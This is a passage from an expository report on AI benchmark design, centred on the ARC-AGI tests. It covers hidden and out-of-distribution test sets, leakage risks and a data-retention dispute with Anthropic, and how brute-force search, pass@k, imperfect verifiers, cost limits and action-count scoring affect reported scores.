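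The foundation concluded that hidden tasks should be out-of-distribution, meaning drawn from a different range of tasks than those a system could have practised on. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, so hidden games outnumber public ones by more than four to one. The hidden games use a wider variety of mechanics, have limited overlap with the public games, and combine mechanics in more demanding ways. A developer who generated a million variants of the public games would therefore get much less useful practice for the hidden ones.

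*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of preparation that the foundation wants to discount. Task-specific overfitting means building or training a system with knowledge of the exact games it will be tested on. To show how easy this is, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation never includes public-game scores on its official leaderboard. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training it on generated look-alikes. Using different games in the hidden set makes this harder, but the foundation can't inspect a company's training data to see whether it happened.

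Making the hidden games different from the public ones also makes overfitting harder to detect. When public and hidden tasks are equally hard, a much higher public score suggests that a system has overfitted to the public ones. When they differ, the gap may only reflect difficulty. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder. Its technical report describes the public games as easier, but its testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Because the difficulty can differ, the policy accepts a gap of up to 15 percentage points between the two scores when verifying outside submissions on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 3 on ARC-AGI-2.

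The foundation also checks whether the gap narrows over time, which could mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap must narrow anyway as both scores approach 100%, so this check is least informative about the strongest models.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from the previous record of 7.8% held by GPT-5.6 Sol. The jump raised the question of whether developers could still practise for the new format. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credited the model with strong logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that, unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after the format became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, though it has not explained the gain.

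Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, offered a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre.

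Kamradt replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite doing much worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also improved more broadly on Witness. Two games are too few to draw a conclusion from. The difference in overall gains is better evidence that some of the jump was specific to ARC-AGI-3, although the same improvement in reasoning may simply raise scores on the two tests by different amounts.

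### What secrecy costs

Anyone can read GSM8K's questions and point out a mistake in the answer key, but outsiders can't check a hidden test for ambiguous questions, wrong answers or questions too similar to public ones. They have to trust the organisation that runs it. ARC Prize tries to earn that trust by publishing its testing code and models' results on public tasks. A panel of three outside academics also reviews its methods and data security, but does not check every result. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies and says that donors get no special access to the hidden tasks.

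Each time the foundation tests a commercial model, it risks leaking the questions, because it sends semi-private tasks to computers it does not control. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from 14 developers with dates between 9 June and 20 November 2026 alone. The foundation requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of the prompts or replies. It also leaves web search off, since a model's search queries could reveal a task, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. The foundation still admits that limited leaks are possible, and outsiders cannot confirm that a company deleted the data.

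### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the foundation's zero-retention rule conflicted with an Anthropic safety policy. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, one of a group of powerful models that it calls Mythos-class. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required the company to keep all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform, so that it could look for misuse. The policy applied even to customers who previously had zero retention.

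The foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. Anthropic had promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data, in a statement quoted in lebovic's online discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. That promise covered deliberate training, but a stored copy can also leak by accident or reach staff who review it. Anthropic also had a reasonable case for retaining the data, since without records it is harder to spot a customer who spreads an attack over many harmless-looking requests.

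Business customers also objected, and Anthropic changed its policy within three months. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the change as a response to their complaints. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported on 2 September that automated monitoring would instead run on customers' own cloud systems. By late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). But the 30-day rule remained the default. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that Fable models up to version 5.2 are available with zero retention only if the company expressly authorises it.

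The foundation eventually tested Fable 5, and ARC Prize lists it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three, including 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. The table does not include the data terms for either model. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic granted an exemption, since the foundation requires zero retention from every provider and Anthropic can authorise it case by case.

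## Limiting what brute-force search can win

Hidden and unfamiliar tasks make recall harder, but a system can still try candidate solutions until one works. This works when there are few enough candidates to go through and a verifier can quickly show which one is right. A bicycle lock with three dials has 1,000 combinations and acts as the verifier by opening only on the right one. A thief who tries one combination a second will open it within 17 minutes. A lock with eight dials could take about three years, and so could a three-dial lock that accepted only one try a day. Benchmark designers can similarly make the candidates too numerous to search, or make feedback on each one scarce or unreliable.

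### What repeated attempts are worth

AI systems often sample candidates from a language model instead of listing them all. The pass@k formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right. A system that is right one time in fifty (p = 0.02) therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, of producing at least one right answer in 100 attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that a system gets this full benefit only if the attempts are independent and a perfect verifier picks out the right answer.

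The formula also applies to one problem at a time, so it gives misleading results for an average over many problems. Suppose a system has a 4% chance on half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is 2%, but 100 attempts will solve only about 49% of the problems, because no number of attempts helps with the other half. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

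Even so, the gains can be very large. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, another set of software repair tasks. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

To estimate pass@k for a problem, Brown and colleagues generated N attempts, counted the c correct ones and calculated

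1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With ten attempts, two of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of these contain no correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@3 is 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

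A high pass@k can mostly reflect the number of attempts rather than the model's ability. Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

That figure also depends on an answer key to pick out the right answer among 10,000 attempts. Without one, the system has to choose which answer to submit. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the MATH problems in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a final answer, such as taking the most common one, and the largest improvement in accuracy between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A right answer that turns up five times in 10,000 attempts is very unlikely to be the most common. So a benchmark that accepts one final answer and gives no feedback removes much of the benefit of sampling, unless the system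 can check its own answers.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

In programming, systems can usually check their answers, but not perfectly. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a benchmark's tests. They took programs that passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and ran them on the larger hidden tests of an extended version. Weaker models' passing programs were more likely to fail the hidden tests. More attempts cannot reduce the share of passing programs that are wrong, so it limits accuracy. For some weaker models, this limit was below what GPT-4o achieved in a single attempt.

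Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when submitting a faulty program is penalised. It was often below ten, even if the attempts were free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem.

Iyengar derives an exact formula for this ceiling. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. One attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of its accepted answers at random, its chance of being right after N attempts is

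S = (a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table applies the formula to a system with p = 0.02 and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Chance of success after 100 attempts | Chance with unlimited attempts |
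|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 100% |
| 1% | 64% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% | 29% |

A verifier that wrongly accepts one answer in twenty removes two-thirds of the benefit of searching here. Correct answers are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false positives than true positives. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern when human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted. The more attempts a model had needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. Adding verifiers may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics questions were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

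These ceilings are visible only when the grader is stricter than the verifier that guided the search. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the false positives if they had graded with HumanEval's own tests. A designer who expects heavy sampling should therefore keep some tests that the system cannot run. The tests also need to give consistent results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results on the same program, so a system that makes many attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Their results were similar when they excluded those problems.

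### Searching for rules on ARC-AGI-1

A solver can use brute-force search on an ARC-AGI grid puzzle by looking for the rule and testing each candidate against the puzzle's examples. Searching for the answer directly is infeasible, because a 10 × 10 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways.

Suppose a programmer writes 100 primitive operations, such as "rotate the grid", "keep only the largest object" or "let everything fall to the bottom". Chaining three of them gives 100^3, or one million, possible programs. The computer runs each program on the first example's input and discards it if the result differs from the example's output. It tests the remaining programs on the other examples, then takes one that fits every example and runs it on the test input. At 10,000 programs a second, the search takes under two minutes.

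The examples are an imperfect verifier, because a wrong rule can fit all of them. In the earlier puzzle about crosses and rings, "copy whatever is not blue" fitted the first two examples as well as the correct rule did, and only the third example ruled it out. The search also fails if the correct rule needs an operation that the programmer did not think of.

Brute-force program search won the first ARC competition in 2020, which drew 913 teams. The best entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and according to *ARC-AGI-3*, most solvers worked in this style for the next three years. A later analysis of all the 2020 entries found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team. ARC Prize says all of these teams used some form of brute-force program search, while Chollet and colleagues say, more cautiously,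 that it was the dominant technique.

The 49% is higher than any one program could have scored by combining the entries. Pooling the teams' results is a form of pass@k, since a puzzle counts as solved if any team's answer matches the key, whereas a contestant would have had to choose among those answers without the key. But the result shows that nearly half the puzzles were solvable by programs with little ability to learn, so a system could have scored close to 50% on the test by solving only those.

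The competitions also allowed a slower kind of search, in which people chose the candidates. Four competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores on them. A team could change its program, see whether the score rose and keep the change if it did, gradually fitting the program to puzzles that nobody on the team had seen. In the 2025 competition, the public leaderboard showed only scores on the semi-private puzzles. The scores on the private puzzles, which decided the prizes, stayed hidden until the competition closed.

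### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

One stated goal of ARC-AGI-2 was to be "less brute-forcible". The designers mostly wrote new puzzles, with larger grids, more objects and several rules that interact. If a search builds programs from 100 primitive operations, each extra step multiplies the number of possible programs by 100. A six-step rule is one of 10^12 programs, and a computer testing 10,000 a second would need about three years to try them all.

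Some puzzles also define their own symbols. In one, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a legend, and each shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. A search can find this rule only if the available operations include a way to read a legend.

Case and Danger write that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, but Chollet and colleagues claim only that they tried to minimise the problem. They retested the brute-force search program that won in 2020, and its score fell from 17.0% on semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on those from ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also fell, from 53.0% to 3.0%, on the same two sets. Because the new puzzles were harder for every kind of system, and Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, the comparison can't show that ARC-AGI-2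 was especially hard for search.

### Search-based solvers on ARC-AGI-2

Some later attempts at program search also did badly. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (Trelis) describes three months of work on models that write Python programs for the puzzles, which ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private test set. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) used a neural network to guide the search and kept training the network during the test on the programs it had tried. This worked better than search alone for the same number of candidate programs, but it did not solve any of the private puzzles.

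AlexNot, the program by Case and Danger described earlier, did much better without a neural network. It repeatedly alters promising candidate programs, guided by its hand-written detectors, to find the one that describes the examples most compactly. It scored 13.33% on the public set, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. The third-placed team in the 2025 competition scored 12.64% on the private set. Chollet and colleagues put the cost of that year's winning entry at about $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times AlexNot's.

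The score comparison is less reliable than the cost comparison. People found the public and private sets almost equally hard, but the sets may still differ in difficulty for a program. Case and Danger could also look at the public puzzles while writing the detectors. Better evidence comes from combining AlexNot with NVARC, the winning system from 2025. The combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles, while NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private set. The gap doesn't measure exactly what AlexNot added, because the two hidden sets are different, but it suggests that a very cheap search can still solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that a neural network misses.

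Other solvers use a language model to propose candidates, and the number they need has fallen sharply. Ryan Greenblatt's solver reached 43% on a public version of ARC-AGI-1, as Berman recounts in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. Greenblatt's solver sampled about 8,000 programs per puzzle, and Berman's sampled up to 500, according to the notes in the code repository *arc agi*. Berman's later solver, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, tried at most 40 sets of plain-English instructions. The model wrote 30 and tested them on the examples. If none worked, it revised the best five separately, then wrote five more that combined ideas from the best ones. The solver scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

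In the pass@k formula, these solvers improved by raising p, the chance that a single candidate is right, while k fell. A solver that tries 40 candidates where a blind search would try a million is barely using brute force. By December 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with language-model agents that write and test programs. ARC-AGI-2 had made it much harder to list every short program, but any system that could propose a reasonable program could still check and correct it against the examples.

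### Random play in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 games have no worked examples to check a rule against. A player can still press keys at random and see whether the next level appears, so the foundation tested how far random play would get. Its software played each game in three ways:

- A random run of up to 50,000 steps looked for levels that a player could win by accident.
- A run of up to 1,000,000 steps checked that random play did not beat any level after the first.
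- Another run of 1,000,000 steps, covering all levels, looked mainly for crashes and other faults.

The foundation also had software map each level as a graph, in which every distinct state is a point and every action is an arrow to the next state. Suppose a token stands at the left end of a row of four squares, the exit is at the right end, and the player can press left or right. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten key presses but only four states, because many sequences lead to the same place. Merging those sequences makes it possible to calculate a random player's chance of winning instead of estimating it from repeated play. In this example, the chance of reaching the exit in three presses is 1 in 8.

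Most levels have too many states to map completely, but a partial map can still cap the chance of winning by random play. Suppose a random player wins inside the mapped part once in 50,000 tries and leaves it once in 20,000. Even if the player won every time it left, its total chance of winning would be only 7 in 100,000.

The foundation's rule was that a random player should win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, but repeated tries can still produce a win. At exactly that rate, the chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%, in 1,000 tries and 63% in 10,000. If a try lasts 100 steps, the million-step run amounts to 10,000 tries, so it would have a 63% chance of beating a level at the limit. Winning a whole game at random is far less likely, because the player must win the levels in order. With 1,000 tries at each of the five levels after the first, the chance of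 beating all five is about 1 in 128,000.

The first level is exempt from the 1 in 10,000 rule because it is a tutorial, and an easy win helps show players what counts as winning. In the game ls20, a random player wins the first level once in 355 tries, about 28 times the usual limit, and has a 94% chance of winning at least once in 1,000 tries. The first level has the least weight in the scoring, which limits how much such wins can raise a score.

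### Why guided search won the 2025 preview

Search becomes much more powerful once the player learns which actions are worth trying, even if it learns nothing else about the game. The foundation saw this in a 30-day competition in summer 2025, before the full set of games existed. It released three games and tested entries on three hidden ones.

The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. While playing, it trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then favoured those actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that on vc33, a game controlled by clicking, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks with no result, then learned which parts of the screen responded and concentrated on them.

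Learning which cells matter can greatly improve the odds of winning by random clicking. The screen has 4,096 cells. If a level requires three particular clicks in a row, a player who clicks at random has about a 1 in 69 billion chance of making them, so the level easily meets the 1 in 10,000 limit. If the player has learned that only eight cells do anything and clicks only those, the chance rises to 1 in 512. A few thousand more clicks will then probably win the level, even though the player still has no idea what the game is about.

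StochasticGoose completed 18 levels in this way, using 255,964 actions. Blind Squirrel, which came second, built a graph of the states it had seen and stopped trying actions that led in circles or changed nothing. It completed 13 levels and scored 6.71%. ARC Prize admitted that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search" and said it would use the results to make later games more resistant. But testing with a purely random player can't show how well a level resists a player that learns which actions matter, so designers would also need to run programs like StochasticGoose on new games.

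Counting actions discourages this kind of search, because clicks that reveal little still count against the player's score. Fluxonian, another preview entry, used a language model and completed only five levels. It still scored 8.04%, more than Blind Squirrel, because it used 11,890 actions compared with Blind Squirrel's 109,108.

Action counts do not limit search that happens outside the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened on screen, and plan inside it. Once the program is accurate, a model can try thousands of moves there without using any actions in the game. This is legitimate because planning is one of the abilities the games are meant to test, and the model has to work out the rules before search is useful.

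The harness reached about 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but part of that score came from repeated attempts. Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 played that game too, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score.

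## Scoring by cost and by number of actions

A benchmark can also let systems search as much as they like but penalise them for it. If every try on a three-dial bicycle lock cost a dollar, a thief would spend about $500 on average to open it, so stealing a $100 bicycle would not be worthwhile. AI benchmarks account for search by measuring the money a system spends on each task, giving it a fixed allowance of hardware and time, or counting the actions it takes in the test environment.

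### The price of o3's score

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results at two settings, which differed in how many samples the system drew per puzzle.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
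| 6 | 75.7% | about $27 | $2,680 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much computation to gain 11.8 points. Each extra puzzle solved cost roughly $38,000, whereas a person would have solved a puzzle for about $5.

The extra samples bought only the last part of the score. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had managed 5%, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of computation spent on a model of that generation would have produced o3's results. OpenAI had also trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and nobody had tested a version without that training. (The 53.0% given earlier for o3 belongs to the different version that OpenAI released in April 2025.)

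The foundation has reported a measure of efficiency with every score since ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reasoned that brute-force search could eventually solve the puzzles with unlimited resources. They started with cost because it is the easiest measure to compare between people and machines.

### What a dollar measures

The cost of a run depends on prices as well as the amount of computation. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when the foundation tested it, so the foundation used the prices of other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the cheaper setting on the 400 public puzzles. The foundation's table now gives $66,772 for the same run. That row apparently still uses the price of o1-pro, while the semi-private rows use the lower price of o3-pro. At the o1-pro rate, the cheaper semi-private run would have cost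 about $20,000 and exceeded the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, which ARC Prize credited it with meeting. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported a much higher estimate for the 1,024-sample setting than today's $4,560, although the computation had not changed.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes two ways to combine cost with score. An evaluator can fix a high level of spending and report the score, or fix a target score and report the least spending that reaches it. The first gives no definite answer if the score keeps rising with more spending, and the second gives none if the system never reaches the target.

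Dividing score by cost is worse than reporting the two separately, because the ratio mostly rewards low cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, calculates that NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, earned 120 points per dollar on ARC-AGI-2. A combination of several leading models scored 72.9% to NVARC's 24%, but earned only about 2 points per dollar. By the same calculation, AlexNot, the program that scored 13.33% at $0.000035 per puzzle, earned about 380,000.

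The foundation therefore plots score against cost and lets readers judge the trade-off. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows why both numbers are useful. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Berman's solver scored 29.4% for $3,648, and a solver by Eric Pang that builds up a library of programs scored 26.0% for $476. Berman's scored 3.4 points higher but cost nearly eight times as much.

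### Falling prices

About a year after the o3 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues put the fall in cost at about 390-fold and attribute it mainly to drawing fewer samples, not to more efficient reasoning. The prices partly support this explanation. The o3 test cost $4,560 per puzzle for 1,024 samples, or about $4.45 per sample, so the cost of one puzzle with GPT-5.2 Pro would have paid for two or three o3 samples.

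However, needing far fewer samples is itself an improvement, and it cannot explain every drop in cost. The survey also lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7% for $0.17 per puzzle, about a twenty-sixth of the price of a single o3 sample. Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles, which cost figures do not show.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, also found a steep fall in the lowest price of reaching a given score on five other benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 13-fold a year on average, more slowly for game-based puzzles (7 to 10-fold) and faster for mathematics (16 to 19-fold). For any particular score, it fell fastest at the start, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman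 and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Costs are clearly falling, but the rate depends on the test and on how recently models first reached a given score.

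A fixed dollar limit therefore becomes looser every year. If costs fall 13-fold annually, the organisers would have to cut a $10,000 limit to about $770 after one year and $59 after two to keep it equally strict. A run like o3's, at $456,000, would come within the original $10,000 limit after about 18 months, or after two years at the slower 7-fold rate. The real fall was quicker, since GPT-5.2 Pro beat o3's score within a year at a cost of about $1,200 per 100 puzzles. To keep out expensive search for longer, a designer needs to tie the limit to an amount that changes over time, such as what a person would charge for the same task.

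The foundation has not kept to its own cost limit. The ARC Prize testing policy caps every semi-private run at $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a note that it lists only systems below that amount. But all twelve runs the foundation published for GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. It had good reason to publish them, because the leaderboard would have been less informative without the strongest model, but the limit can't have restrained anyone's search.

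### Fixed hardware and time

Giving every entrant the same computer for a fixed time avoids the problem of changing prices. In 12 hours, a program that tests 10,000 candidates a second can test 432 million, whatever computing costs that year. An entrant can do better only by writing faster software or choosing better candidates.

The ARC competitions, which run on the data-science contest website Kaggle, work this way. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* describes enforced limits on computation in the prize track, and Vahdati and colleagues value the allowance at $50. NVARC scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 within this allowance, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, the best commercial system in the survey, scored 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle.

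The competition can't show how Gemini would do under the same limit, since companies don't submit their leading models to it. The foundation's other track admits such models and mainly limits spending. Outside submissions must finish within 12 hours, but ARC Prize lets entrants rent other computers during that time.

Neither track counts the cost of work done before the test. The foundation's policy for outside submissions sets no limit on the computation used to train a model. NVARC's $0.20 per puzzle therefore leaves out the cost of generating its practice puzzles and training on them. A team can spend heavily on training to make its test-time search cheaper, and its cost per task will reflect the saving but not the training expense.

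### Charging by the action

In ARC-AGI-3, each action taken in the game counts against the score. The number of actions doesn't depend on prices or hardware, and it can be measured for people as well as machines. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its measure relative human action efficiency. It is modelled on a robot navigation score based on whether the robot reaches its destination and how long its route is.

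For level l of a game with n levels, let h_l be the human baseline and a_l the number of actions the system takes. The baseline is the median action count among the people who completed that level on their first encounter with the game. (With an even number of people, it is the higher of the two middle counts.) The score for a completed level is

S_l = min( 1.15, (h_l / a_l)² )

and an uncompleted level scores 0. If the system completes the first k levels, its score for the game is

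E = min( Σ_{l=1..k} l / Σ_{l=1..n} l , Σ_{l=1..n} l · S_l / Σ_{l=1..n} l )

The second term is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. The first term is a ceiling equal to the share of levels completed, with the same weights. The benchmark score is the plain average of E over all the games.

Suppose people need 10 actions on each of five levels. An agent takes 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first four and fails the last.

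| Level (and weight) | Agent's actions | h / a | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | not completed | – | 0 | 0 |
| Total (15) | | | | 4.00 |

The agent's score is 4/15, or about 27%. If only completion counted, with the same weights, it would score 10/15, or 67%. If the ratio weren't squared, it would score 37%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought half marks were too generous for a system that takes twice as many actions as a person.

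This scoring severely penalises blind search. StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview, used about 14,000 actions for every level it completed. On a level that takes people 50 actions, using that many would now earn a score of roughly 0.001%.

To save money, the foundation ends an official run when the model has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%, so the paper's example of an agent that takes 100 actions on a 10-action level and scores 1% could not occur in an official test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect of this cut-off on scores as negligible. The effect is negligible on the level where the run stops, but the levels come in order, so the agent also loses every later one. An agent that spent 60 actions on a 10-action first level and then matched people on the other four would score 94% without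 the cut-off and zero with it. The rule could therefore hide the ability of a system that learns slowly at first and then plays well.

### The 115% cap and the change of rules

The formula above follows the prose of *ARC-AGI-3*, in which a level score runs from 0% to 115%. The paper's printed equation instead caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which gives a maximum of about 132%. ARC Prize's current scoring documentation also caps a level score at 115%, so the equation probably has the square in the wrong place.

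The difference between the prose version and the printed equation affects only systems that beat the human baseline, and the game score is capped at 100% either way. But it changes how many actions a very efficient agent can take on one level and still get full marks for the game. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of the example game. It can then take up to 11 actions on the last level and still score 100% under the prose version, or up to 16 under the printed equation.

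The rule also changed soon after the March 2026 launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original version, which used the second-best of ten players as the baseline and gave no credit for beating it. ARC Prize switched to the median player and the 1.15 cap on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two problems with scoring against a baseline. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best route out of reach, and a very tight baseline then lowered the player's score heavily. Players who easily beat the baseline on almost every level could also fall short of 100% because of one poor level.

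The foundation put the overall effect at about half a percentage point, but the leading models were then scoring below 1%. The change matters much more for a system that plays about as well as people. If the second-best player took 10 actions on a level and the median player took 14, an agent that took 14 would have scored 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. A perfect score now means matching a typical successful player, a lower standard than the one announced at launch.

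### Search that costs no actions

The designers intended the action count as a proxy for several resources, including data, time, computation and risk. But their definition of an action excludes reasoning steps, calls to software tools and retries inside the model, because none of these changes the game. The count therefore cannot be a proxy for computation.

This is why Zeng and colleagues' harness could search in a simulated copy of each game without adding to its action count. Suppose again that people need 10 actions on a level. An agent spends 8 actions finding out what each key does, writes a program that simulates the game, and tries a million sequences of moves in the simulator. It finds one that wins in 6 moves and plays it. The benchmark counts 14 actions, so the agent scores 51%. If the next level has the same rules and also takes 6 moves, the agent can skip the exploration and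 score 115%. People can also think without adding to their action count, but nobody can rehearse a million sequences in their head.

Several other developers have built systems of this kind. The ARC Prize community leaderboard lists Sergey Rodionov's baseline1 at 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400. Ryan Brown's Retrodict, listed at 99.9% for $654, goes further in using computation, which doesn't count as an action, to save actions. It acts on a theory about the rules only if the theory reproduces everything recorded so far. Both scores are self-reported and come from games that developers could study in advance. Building a simulator does not guarantee success. DreamTeam also builds one, and it scored 38.1% on the same games for $18,000.

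Although an action count ignores computation, it includes the actions an agent takes to discover the rules, so it is a reasonable measure of how much experience a system needs to learn a game. Chollet's formula for intelligence also leaves out computation, and gives a system a lower score the more information it needs. But an action count is a poor measure of planning, because a computer that knows the rules can often find a short route by exhaustive search and get the same score as a player who saw it at once.

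ARC Prize saw this happen with GPT-6 Astra. In a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code, Astra built a separate set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, models of the game's state, search algorithms and planners. In longer runs, these tools grew into small software libraries. The programs described earlier for the maze game tu93 came from the PRO-LONG run. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its tests had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

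Astra also needed few actions without those tools. In a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. The foundation found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it has learned the rules. It had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from machines after machines could finish the games. For models that play this efficiently, the efficiency part of the formula adds little information beyond the number of levels completed.

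### What Astra's runs cost

Astra's costs don't fit the pattern seen with o3, which scored higher when it used more computation. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote, while the provider's harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories.

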